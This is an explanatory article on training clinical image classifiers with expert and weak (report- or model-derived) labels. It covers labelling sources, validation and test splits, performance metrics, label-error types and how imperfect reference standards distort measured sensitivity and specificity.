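# Training clinical classifiers on expert and weak labels: reliability risks and the design of validation splits

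## What are expert and weak labels, and what do the training, validation and test sets do?

A medical classifier is a program that takes a case, such as a chest X-ray, a tissue slide or an electrocardiogram, and estimates the probability that the patient has a given condition. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network learns its diagnostic rules from cases that developers supply with labels, which are the answers they want it to give. An optimisation procedure measures how far the network's probabilities are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this many thousands of times. The labels are the network's only information about which cases have the condition, so if they are wrong in some regular way, the network will tend to learn the same errors.

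The safest labels are expert labels, each set by a qualified clinician who examined the case for that purpose. They are scarce mainly because clinicians' time is scarce. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, a 2019 preprint by Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, cites a median reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds per chest X-ray from earlier literature. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 1,360 hours, or some eight months of full-time work, to label the 50,000 X-rays in the study's largest training set. Tissue slides take longer, around 30 minutes each by the estimate in *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* (Marini, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025). Experts also disagree, so careful studies pay several of them to read each case and then need adjudication, a procedure for settling on one label. The crowds of untrained annotators hired to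 label ordinary images can't replace these experts, because they can't reliably read X-rays.

A weak label is a cheap, less reliable label from a source other than an expert. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* also counts training on "incomplete" labels as weak supervision, which includes collections where most slides have no label. The narrower sense, a label that exists but may well be wrong, is the one that matters for mixing expert and weak labels.

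Most weak labels in medicine come from hospital paperwork. A radiologist who reads an X-ray for ordinary care writes a report, and a labeller (the software, rule or model that produces weak labels) can convert the text into a yes or no for each disease. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule-based labeller for chest X-ray reports. It finds mentions of 14 observations, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines them into one label per observation. A general language model can now do the same job without hand-written rules. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in a template from German reports on clavicle, elbow and thumb X-rays, then trained image classifiers on the answers. GPT-4o filled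 in 98.6% of the labels correctly, judged mainly against the reports rather than the images.

Diagnosis codes are another source of labels. In *Automated diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease using deep learning*, Vaid, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect this lung disease from electrocardiograms. They counted a recording as positive if it came from the six months before the patient's first code for the disease. They note that hospitals record such codes for billing.

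In pathology, the usual weak label is one diagnosis for a whole slide. According to Marini and colleagues, the tissue that justifies the diagnosis may fill only 1–2% of the image. A correct slide label can therefore be wrong for nearly every small patch cut from the slide.

Finally, the output of one model can serve as the label for another. Irvin and colleagues tried this on their uncertain cases. They trained a network without the uncertain labels, replaced those labels with the network's predicted probabilities, and trained on the result. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) built a longer chain by using a large language model to extract labels for 76 kinds of abnormality from reports, then training its own labeller on them.

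### How weak labels became common

Chest X-rays came first because hospitals hold many of them with reports attached. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) searched the archive of the US National Institutes of Health's hospital for eight disease names and assembled 108,948 images from 32,717 patients. The largest previous public collection had 7,470 images. Finding the disease names was easier than determining whether a report said the disease was present, since radiologists name many diseases only to rule them out. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple text pattern may catch the first negation and miss the others, so Wang and colleagues wrote rules based on the sentence's grammatical structure instead.

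CheXpert followed in 2019 with 224,316 X-rays, and its labeller was also used to label MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110 images and is described in *VisualCheXbert* (2021). Irvin and colleagues considered the earlier benchmark, by then known as ChestX-ray14, a poor basis for comparing models because its test labels also came from an automatic labeller. They therefore had radiologists label studies directly from the images, 200 for validation and another 500 for testing. This design, with weak labels for training and expert labels for validation and testing, has been influential.

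Writing a good labeller still took substantial engineering for every new disease. Dunnmon and colleagues tried to reduce this work with programmed labelling rules. A clinician writes a handful of short rules, each of which takes a report and votes "normal" or "abnormal", or abstains. One rule might vote "abnormal" whenever a word begins with "pneumo", and another might vote "normal" on short reports, which tend to describe normal cases. Because the rules overlap and conflict, a statistical model estimates how accurate each one is and how much they duplicate one another. It does this without true labels, using the rules' pattern of agreement across thousands of reports, and it works only if most of the rules are better than chance. The model then combines the weighted votes into a single probability for each case, and the image network trains against that probability instead of a hard yes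 or no. Once trained, the network takes only the image as input.

Clinicians wrote an average of 14 rules per task, in less than a day. Dunnmon and colleagues compared networks trained using these rules with networks trained on either the full hand-labelled set or a tenth of it. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Rules | Trained on rule-made labels | Trained on all hand labels | Trained on a tenth of the hand labels |
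|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | 20 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Abnormal knee X-ray | 18 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Bleeding on head CT | 7 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Seizure onset on EEG | 11 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Models trained on weak labels beat those trained on the smaller hand-labelled sets by an average of 8.5 points (hundredths of AUC). Most of that lead comes from head CT, where a tenth of the hand labels meant only 400 scans; across the other three tasks the lead is about 3 points. The hand labels for the CT training set came from a single annotator reading each report, not the scan, so the CT result compares two ways of using reports. All the cases also came from one hospital. Still, a day of writing rules produced models that performed nearly as well as those trained on months or years of hand labelling, which was enough to make the approach attractive.

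Language models have since removed much of the remaining labour. *More performant and scalable* (2025) describes prompting a language model to mark 18 conditions as present or absent in each radiology report. An image model trained on those labels performed about as well as models trained on labels from more expensive methods.

### Three sets and the decisions they support

Developers divide their labelled cases into three sets. They use the training set to fit the classifier's parameters. They use the validation set to choose the network design, when to stop training, and the decision threshold, which is the probability above which the classifier raises an alarm. Once all these choices are final, they use the test set only to measure how well the finished classifier performs, so that people can decide whether to rely on it.

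In CheXpert, for example, Irvin and colleagues trained networks on the weak labels, handling the "uncertain" ones in five different ways, such as counting them all as positive or all as negative. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that point in training, every 4,800 steps. They used the 200 expert-labelled validation studies to pick the ten best checkpoints from each run, and then the best way of handling uncertain labels for each disease. They used the 500 test studies only after making these choices. Kreutzer and colleagues split their cases 64/16/20 into training, validation and test sets and used the validation set to fix the decision threshold. GPT-4o had labelled both the training and validation sets, and humans had checked only the test labels, so the threshold was based on weak labels.

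The selected network's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because selection favors networks that happened to do well on those cases, so the final score should come from a separate test set. Suppose ten candidate networks all have a true AUC of 0.80, and the validation set measures each with an independent error of about 0.03 (one standard deviation). The best of the ten will then score about 0.85 on average. Real candidates are scored on the same validation cases and so share some of their error, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. In CheXpert, the best treatment of uncertain labels for consolidation beat the runner-up by 0.939 to 0.938, which is only weak evidence that it is better.

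A test set drawn from the same hospital as the development data measures performance only on that hospital's patients. An external test uses patients from a hospital or period that supplied no development data. Vaid and colleagues held back all data from one of their five New York hospitals for external testing, and added recordings from the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort.

In machine learning, "validation" means the step between training and testing, when a model is tuned or selected. In medicine it usually means confirming that a finished product works, which is the job of the test set. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 201 papers on diagnostic deep learning that used the word. It meant tuning in 118 of them (58.7%), testing in 74 (36.8%), and both in nine. A clinician who reads that an algorithm reached some accuracy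 "in validation" may therefore mistake a tuning score for a test result.

Attempts to standardise the term "validation" have not settled its meaning. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a reporting guideline, discourages the word and suggests "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, reserves "validation" for confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. The guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), also asks manufacturers not to apply the word to training or tuning. Yet *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, a tutorial written to clear up such terms, describes validation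 data as data for "internal testing of the trained model". Readers can be sure what a study means by the word only by checking how it used the cases. Below, "validation set" means the cases used to choose among versions of a model.

### Measuring performance

Take an invented test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At some decision threshold the classifier produces these counts:

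| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 80 | 90 |
| Classifier negative | 20 | 810 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. The chance that an alarm is right is a separate figure, here 80 of 170, or 47%, which also depends heavily on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 10 diseased patients in the 1,000, about 7% of alarms would be right.

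Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a single pair of values describes the classifier at only one threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random diseased patient scores higher than a random healthy one. If three diseased patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the diseased patient scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

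The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it at 0.83 but harm the classifier's calibration, making the probabilities badly misleading. When a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability have the disease. A classifier can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated, and doctors who act on the stated probability need both good ranking and good calibration.

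All of these figures depend on the reference standard, the labels that a study treats as correct when it measures performance. If those labels are wrong, the table of counts will be wrong too. Tejani and colleagues prefer "reference standard" to the more familiar "ground truth" because in medicine the truth behind a label is often uncertain.

### Notation and two kinds of label error

Write *x* for a case (the image or recording), *y* for its true label and *ỹ* for its weak label, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. A transition matrix *T* collects the chances of each outcome of labelling:

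*T*(*i*, *j*) = P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*),

the probability that a case whose true label is *i* receives the weak label *j*. With two classes, two numbers describe the whole matrix: *T*(1, 0), the chance that a diseased case gets a negative label, and *T*(0, 1), the chance that a healthy case gets a positive one.

When a disease is rare, even small entries in *T* can make a large share of the positive labels wrong. If *T*(1, 0) is 0.10 and *T*(0, 1) is 0.02, the labeller marks 90 of the 100 diseased patients in the same group of 1,000 as positive, along with 18 of the 900 healthy ones. One in six of its 108 positive labels is wrong, although it labels about 97% of patients correctly.

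A matrix like this fully describes the errors only if they are random, meaning that among cases of the same true class, the chance of an error does not depend on what the case looks like. In symbols, P(*ỹ* | *y*, *x*) = P(*ỹ* | *y*). Marini and colleagues deliberately introduced random label errors by flipping a set percentage of their coeliac-disease labels, regardless of what the slides showed.

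Systematic label error recurs on cases of the same kind, so a classifier can learn it. The matrix doesn't distinguish it from random error. One labeller might miss a random tenth of diseased cases and another might miss the tenth with the smallest lesions. Both have *T*(1, 0) = 0.10, but only the second labeller's errors train the network to classify small lesions as healthy tissue. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, a rule for labelling chest X-ray reports marks any finding after the word "exclude" as absent, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) becomes a negative label every time. Radiologists presumably write that phrase when the signs are faint, so the wrong labels would be concentrated in the X-rays where a missed pneumothorax is most likely.

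## How do weak labels and expert labels go wrong?

Most weak labels in radiology depend on both the radiologist's reading of the image and the labeller's reading of the report. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The effusion can be missed at several steps between the image and the label.

A radiologist may miss a pleural effusion, perhaps because they have just found the broken rib that the referring doctor asked about and don't look hard for fluid beneath it. They may also see the fluid but leave it out of the report, perhaps because it is expected after a recent operation and needs no action. Or they may use a different threshold from the developers and call a trace of fluid normal. Even if the report mentions the effusion, the labeller may misread the sentence, for example by applying a "no" that belongs to another finding.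 Labellers commonly treat anything the report doesn't mention as absent, so an omission produces the same negative label as a careful "no effusion".

A better labeller can fix only misreadings of the report, because the radiologist's misses, omissions and thresholds are already in the text. Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*, measured how much these affect labels at King's College Hospital in London. Neuroradiologists labelled brain scans from their reports, then labelled 500 of the scans again from the images. Since neuroradiologists read the reports themselves, without software, differences between the two sets of labels mostly reflect what the reports left out.

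Labels taken from the reports correctly identified 98.7% of abnormal scans, 97.9% of masses and 94.4% of recent strokes, but only 70.0% of cases of hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain's cavities) and 69.2% of haemorrhages. Only 250 of the scans had labels for specific conditions, so the figures for rarer conditions rest on few cases. But the hospital's neuroradiologists gave a plausible explanation for the missed haemorrhages. One or two tiny old bleeds are common in ageing brains, and a radiologist may see no reason to mention them. A classifier trained on labels with this systematic error would tend to learn that small bleeds are normal.

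### Two radiologists check the public chest X-ray labels

A more basic problem with the labels in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is that Irvin and colleagues' rule-based software often misreads the report. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. On MIMIC-CXR, one radiologist disagreed with 58 of the 120 labels and the other with 49. On CheXpert, they disagreed with 61 and 60, about half. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist accepted.

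| Public label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Rafferty and Rajan then went back to the original reports for the images where at least one radiologist had rejected the label. In CheXpert there were 70 such images. The report agreed with the radiologist in 64 of them, with the public label in five, and with neither in one. The counts for MIMIC-CXR were 61, eight and five, which add up to 74, although the paper gives the total as 71. On either total, the report agreed with the radiologist more than four times in five. So in most of these cases the software had misread a correct report. For example,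 it gave a pneumonia label to a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

The review doesn't give an error rate for either collection as a whole. Five of the six groups consisted of images with a positive label, so it provides a lot of evidence about false positives and little about disease that the labeller missed. The lung cancer row also makes the labels look worse than they are. Neither collection has a lung cancer label, so Rafferty and Rajan used "lung lesion", a broader category that doesn't imply cancer. Excluding that row, the radiologists accepted between 52% and 65% of the labels.

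Some of the images were also hard to read. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of them. Usually, one accepted the finding while the other saw nothing or couldn't make it out. Even so, each radiologist rejected more than half of the pneumonia labels in both collections. A test set with labels like these can't show how well a classifier detects pneumonia.

### Checking a labeller against reports

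Language models make fewer mistakes in reading reports than the older software, and researchers have begun using them to clean existing datasets. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with labels for 18 abnormalities. The model's answers for 24,434 reports matched 96.4% of the existing labels.

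The remaining 3.6% of the almost 440,000 labels amounts to nearly 16,000 disagreements. About a third were about lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where agreement was only 79.4%. Radiologists checked a sample of the disputed labels against the reports. Excluding the few cases where both labels were defensible, they agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements about lymphadenopathy and 72 of 97 about other abnormalities. Many of the lymphadenopathy disagreements were about thresholds. Some of the old labels seem to have been positive for any mention of small lymph nodes, while GPT-5.4's labels depended on whether the report described enlarged ones.

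GPT-5.4 was still wrong in about a quarter of the general disputes. On 100 randomly chosen reports, its average F1 score was 95.1%, only slightly above the old labels' 93.8%. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct. A majority vote of three language models scored 96.0%.

All these figures measure agreement with the reports, because the radiologists read the text and not the CT scans, a limitation that Yamagishi and colleagues state. In the London results, a language model that found every haemorrhage mentioned in the reports would have a sensitivity of 100% against the text but would still miss about 31% of the haemorrhages visible on the scans. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's high accuracy in Kreutzer and colleagues' study.

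### The same X-rays with two sets of labels

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset, XQA-Chest, to measure the gap between chest X-ray images and their reports. The dataset includes 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled every X-ray without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. Because radiologists labelled both, software errors do not affect the comparison.

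The two sets of labels often disagreed. Across 12 abnormalities, image readers marked 794 findings as present, but 469 of those (59%) were absent in the report labels. Of the 618 findings present in the report labels, image readers marked 245 (40%) as absent. The direction of the disagreement depended on the finding. Reports usually didn't include the atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) that image readers saw, and image readers usually didn't mark the consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) that reports described.

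Fytas and colleagues then tested a range of existing classifiers against both sets of labels. For consolidation, the average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, a general term for a whiter area on the X-ray, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 or 0.74 against the report labels, depending on which consultant had labelled the reports. The classifiers and X-rays were the same in each comparison, so these differences come entirely from the choice of labels.

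The ranking of the classifiers also changed with the labels used to score them. The classifier that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels, and the one that ranked first for atelectasis on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. The ranking hardly changed for pleural effusion, where the two sets of labels agreed most. Some of these changes may not be meaningful, because many of the classifiers had similar AUCs and a small difference could move one several places.

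A single radiology report can yield different labels depending on which section is used. Reports usually have a "Findings" section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an "Impression" section, which gives the conclusion. Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the two sections separately for 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The average Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers who take labels from reports therefore need to specify which section they used.

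### Which reference standard is clinically right?

One reason to take labels from the report is that the patient's doctors act on it. Another is that its author knew more about the patient than someone reading only the image. A white patch on an X-ray may be infection, fluid from a failing heart, or blood, and a history of fever helps to tell them apart. The senior radiologist who reviewed the Cambridge disagreements thought many arose because the image readers lacked this history. Without it, one reader might choose the broad label "lung opacity" and another the more specific "consolidation". The two consultants' image labels for atelectasis agreed with a kappa of only 0.15, whereas their report labels for the four main findings had kappas between 0.80 and 0.94.

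The high agreement on reports is weak evidence that the labels are correct, however, because two people who read the same sentence should reach the same answer whether or not it is true. Reports also leave out findings for reasons unrelated to whether they are present. The classifier usually receives only the image, so it can't reliably predict a label that depends on, for example, the patient's temperature.

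Fytas and colleagues conclude that neither image labels nor report labels are the better reference in general. Image labels show whether a classifier can detect what is visible, and report labels show whether it agrees with a doctor who knew the case. This seems right, but it leaves a difficulty for products that claim to detect a disease such as pneumonia. Pneumonia is an infection, and a white patch on an X-ray is only a sign of it, yet both sets of labels depend on someone's reading of the same X-ray.

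Experts reading an image can miss much of the disease, as research in dentistry shows. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the system was given, or the source of the labels was unclear. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital dental X-ray revealed only 27% of the disease confirmed by tissue examination, compared with 89% for a three-dimensional scan. A system could therefore agree perfectly with experts reading the X-ray and still miss most of the disease. An independent test, such as a CT scan or a tissue sample, is a better reference standard than any reading of the original image, though often only some patients will have had one.

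### Experts disagree too

Clinical training alone doesn't make someone a reliable labeller. In the London study, a neurologist with ten years' experience of brain MRI spent six months learning to label reports as normal or abnormal. A text classifier trained on the neurologist's labels had an F1 score of 0.76 against the neuroradiologists' consensus, compared with 0.90 for one trained on a neuroradiologist's labels. Benger and colleagues compared only one neurologist with one neuroradiologist, so the difference may partly reflect the individuals.

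Specialists in the same field can also differ widely. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades and applied all 11 to 2,600 snapshots from another intensive-care database. The average kappa between pairs of classifiers was only 0.255, and one pair agreed no better than chance. A hospital using one of these classifiers would in effect be adopting one consultant's judgement.

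The usual remedy is to combine the experts' labels by majority vote, but this worked badly here. Half of the 2,600 snapshots came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and Sylolypavan and colleagues counted A as the right answer for these. The other half came from the last hour before a patient died there, and for these the right answer was E. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on a version of F1 that here amounts to the share of correct answers. The score rose to 0.438 when they took the vote only among the consultants whose grades were easiest for a classifier to reproduce. They recommend checking how "learnable" each expert's labels are before combining them.

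This advice should be treated with caution. A consultant who graded patients on heart rate alone would be very easy to imitate but often wrong. The scoring also rewarded classifiers that readily gave extreme grades, and two of the three consultants with the most learnable labels had the classifiers that correctly gave A most often. In a second experiment, which used five hours of data per patient, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full vote under a version of the scoring that also accepted milder grades. With just 60 training cases, the study is much stronger evidence that consultants differ than that excluding some of them produces better labels.

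### A 1.2% error rate

When a disease is uncommon, even a few mistakes by human graders can badly distort a classifier's test results. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined a nationwide Chinese screening programme for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Trained graders had labelled 736,083 photographs by whether the damage was serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. Measured against those labels, an existing deep-learning algorithm had a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 91.6%. Its sensitivity in earlier laboratory tests had been 92.5%.

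Ophthalmologists re-read a sample of the photographs on which the graders and the algorithm disagreed, without knowing either answer, to find out which was wrong. The graders were wrong in 560 of the 880 photographs (63.6%) that they had marked "refer" and the algorithm had marked "don't refer", but in only 140 of the 2,710 (5.2%) with the opposite disagreement.

Applied to all the disagreements, these rates imply about 8,900 wrong labels, or 1.2% of the total. About 5,900 of them were false positives. That is a tiny share of the 736,083 photographs, but it is 13% of the 45,740 that the graders had labelled positive, and sensitivity depends only on the positives. After the correction, estimated sensitivity rose to 92.1%, while specificity rose only slightly, also to 92.1%. (The paper's abstract gives 92.5% and 98.5%, which are the laboratory figures.)

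Many of the errors were systematic. When graders wrongly marked healthy eyes for referral, the most common probable reason was severe short-sightedness, which changes the appearance of the retina. When they wrongly cleared cases, the most common probable reason was that they had overlooked scars from laser treatment.

The corrected sensitivity is probably a little too high. The ophthalmologists re-read mainly photographs on which the algorithm and the graders disagreed, and every label they changed there turned an apparent mistake by the algorithm into a correct answer. They also checked 200 positives and 1,000 negatives on which the two agreed, and found five wrong labels among the positives and one among the negatives. If those rates held for the whole programme, sensitivity would be about 90.5%. This estimate is rough because it depends on six photographs, but most of the improvement would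 remain.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference standard

Suppose the labeller from the earlier transition-matrix example, which misses 10% of diseased patients and wrongly marks 2% of healthy ones as diseased, now supplies the reference standard for testing a classifier on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. The classifier's true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. We assume that its errors are independent of the reference standard's, so among patients with the same true condition, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

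The reference standard marks 900 diseased patients and 180 healthy ones as positive, 1,080 in all. The classifier flags 855 (95%) of these diseased patients and 9 (5%) of the healthy ones, so its measured sensitivity is 864/1,080, or 0.80.

The reference standard marks the other 8,920 patients as negative, of whom 8,820 are healthy and 100 have the disease. The classifier labels 8,379 of the healthy patients and five of the diseased patients as negative, so its measured specificity is 8,384/8,920, or 0.94.

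Sensitivity has fallen by 15 points and specificity by only one. A formula shows why. If *v* is the share of the reference standard's positive labels that are correct, then

measured sensitivity = *v* × true sensitivity + (1 − *v*) × (1 − true specificity).

Here *v* is 900/1,080, or 5/6. The other sixth of the patients labeled "diseased" are healthy. The classifier usually classifies them correctly as negative, but the test counts these correct results as misses. The same problem affects the negative labels, but only about 1% of them are wrong.

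Sensitivity and specificity are popular partly because, in principle, they don't depend on how common the disease is. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that this holds only if the reference standard is perfect. If 1% of the patients in the example had the disease instead of 10%, more than two thirds of the positive labels would be wrong and the measured sensitivity would be 0.33, even though the classifier and the reference standard's error rates had not changed.

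Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for labels that language models extract from reports. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels wrongly marked 10% of the healthy patients as diseased, a perfect classifier had a measured sensitivity of about 53%. (The abstract attributes this figure to labels that wrongly mark 5%, but the sensitivity would then be 69%.) When 90% of patients had the disease and the labels missed 10% of them, a perfect classifier's measured specificity was about 53%. For rare diseases, a labeller used to measure performance should therefore above all avoid false positives.

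### When the classifier and the reference standard share errors

Errors in the reference standard usually make a good classifier look worse than it is if they are independent of the classifier's own errors, but they can make it look better if the classifier tends to make the same ones. In an extreme case, a classifier that copied the reference standard's answer for every patient in the example would have a measured sensitivity and specificity of 1.00, even though it would miss 10% of patients with the disease and wrongly flag 2% of healthy patients.

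Shared errors can also improve the measured performance of the original classifier, whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. It misses 50 of the 1,000 diseased patients and wrongly flags 450 healthy ones. The table shows how its results change with the overlap between its errors and the reference standard's.

| Overlap between the two sets of errors | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
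|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| As expected from independent errors | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| As large as possible | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If the classifier's errors overlap with the reference standard's as much as possible, the reference standard also misses all 50 patients whom the classifier misses, so none of them counts against the classifier. The classifier also flags all 180 healthy patients whom the reference standard wrongly marks as diseased, so the test counts 180 false alarms as correct.

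Even partly overlapping errors can inflate a test's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test detects only half of typhoid cases and never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with typhoid.

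Classifiers trained on weak labels are especially likely to repeat errors in the test labels if the same labeller produced both sets. Random errors in the test labels mostly lower a classifier's measured performance. But if the labeller marks every "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative, a classifier that has learned to miss faint pneumothoraces will score higher on the test.

Expert labels can share the classifier's errors when both are based on the same image, because the experts and the classifier will both tend to miss what the image shows poorly. In their dental review, Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a commercial product whose sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against the consensus of experts who read the same X-rays, but 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans read without knowledge of the product's output. Differences in the patients or software versions tested may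 explain part of the gap, but shared errors would also produce a gap in this direction.

Many statistical corrections for imperfect reference standards assume that errors are independent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several such methods on simulated data with correlated errors, and all performed poorly. Doing better requires knowing how strongly the errors are correlated, which can't be determined from the flawed labels alone, so someone has to obtain better labels for at least some of the cases.

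Errors in the reference standard may bias two classifiers' scores but leave the difference between them roughly right, if both classifiers are equally exposed to those errors. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference standard and the other's were not. This is a real risk when developers compare a classifier trained on weak labels with one trained on expert labels. If the test labels come from the same labeller as the weak labels, the classifier trained on weak labels has an unfair advantage.

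## When does adding weak labels help a classifier, and when does it harm?

A network trained on 50 expert-labelled slides performs poorly mainly because those slides show too little of the disease. Another 50,000 slides with weak labels would show much more, but they would also teach the network the labeller's mistakes. How much harm the mistakes do depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. A labeller that errs at random on 27% of cases will still label about 73 of 100 similar tumours as cancer, so the network can learn the right answer from the majority. If the labeller regularly mislabels tumours of that kind, adding more of its labels will only make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

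Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, expressed this trade-off as a formula and tested it on three public image collections. Their weak labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical papers. It labels an image by comparing it with short text descriptions, such as "malignant" and "benign", and choosing the closest match. Xu and colleagues then trained smaller networks on different mixtures of these weak labels and expert labels.

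### The formula and the crossover

Write *n* for the number of expert labels and *m* for the number of weak labels. The formula gives the expected error *R*, measured as 1 − AUC:

*R*(*n*, *m*) = α / (*n* + λ*m*)^β + δ / (1 + γ*n*)^ρ + ε

The part with α is the error from a small sample. α sets its size, and β sets how fast it falls as labels accumulate. Each weak label counts as λ expert labels, so both kinds reduce this error.

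The δ term is the systematic error that the network copies from the labeller. This error is δ when weak labels dominate the training set and zero when there are none. γ and ρ set how quickly expert labels correct it. ε is the error that would remain with any number of correct labels.

The crossover is the number of expert labels beyond which adding a given set of weak labels lowers performance. To find it, Xu and colleagues assume that the weak set is large enough to swamp the expert labels. The small-sample error then almost vanishes and the total is about δ + ε. Expert labels alone give α/*n*^β + ε. The two are equal when

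*n* = (α/δ)^(1/β).

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The crossover is then (1/0.1)², or 100 expert labels. With 25 expert labels, the small-sample error is 0.2, and adding the weak labels halves it to 0.1. With 400 expert labels, the small-sample error is only 0.05, and adding the weak labels doubles it to 0.1. A better labeller, with a δ of 0.05, would raise the crossover to 400.

The formula fits the skin and chest results better than a version without the labeller's systematic error, but adding three adjustable parameters almost always improves a fit. In two of the fits to the skin data, λ was 1.46 and 3.84, which would make a weak label worth more than an expert one. The formula is therefore more useful for thinking about the trade-off than for measuring it.

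### What 50,000 weak labels are worth

If the labeller's errors were random, the value of a weak label would depend only on the error rate. When half the cases have the disease, a correct label supplies one bit of information, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A label with error rate η leaves some uncertainty behind:

*H*(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η).

BiomedCLIP's error rate on the pathology images was 27.2%. The binary entropy *H*(0.272) is about 0.844, so each weak label carries about 15.6% as much information as an expert label. By this estimate, 50,000 weak labels would be equivalent to roughly 7,800 expert labels.

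Xu and colleagues could check this because they had correct labels for all the images. They flipped 27.2% of the correct labels at random, then trained on 50,000 of the resulting labels together with between 10 and 1,000 expert labels. This gave AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96. Training on expert labels alone gave 0.936 with 1,000 cases and 0.970 with 5,000. The 50,000 randomly corrupted labels were therefore as useful as a few thousand expert labels at most, which is less than the theory predicts but still a large benefit.

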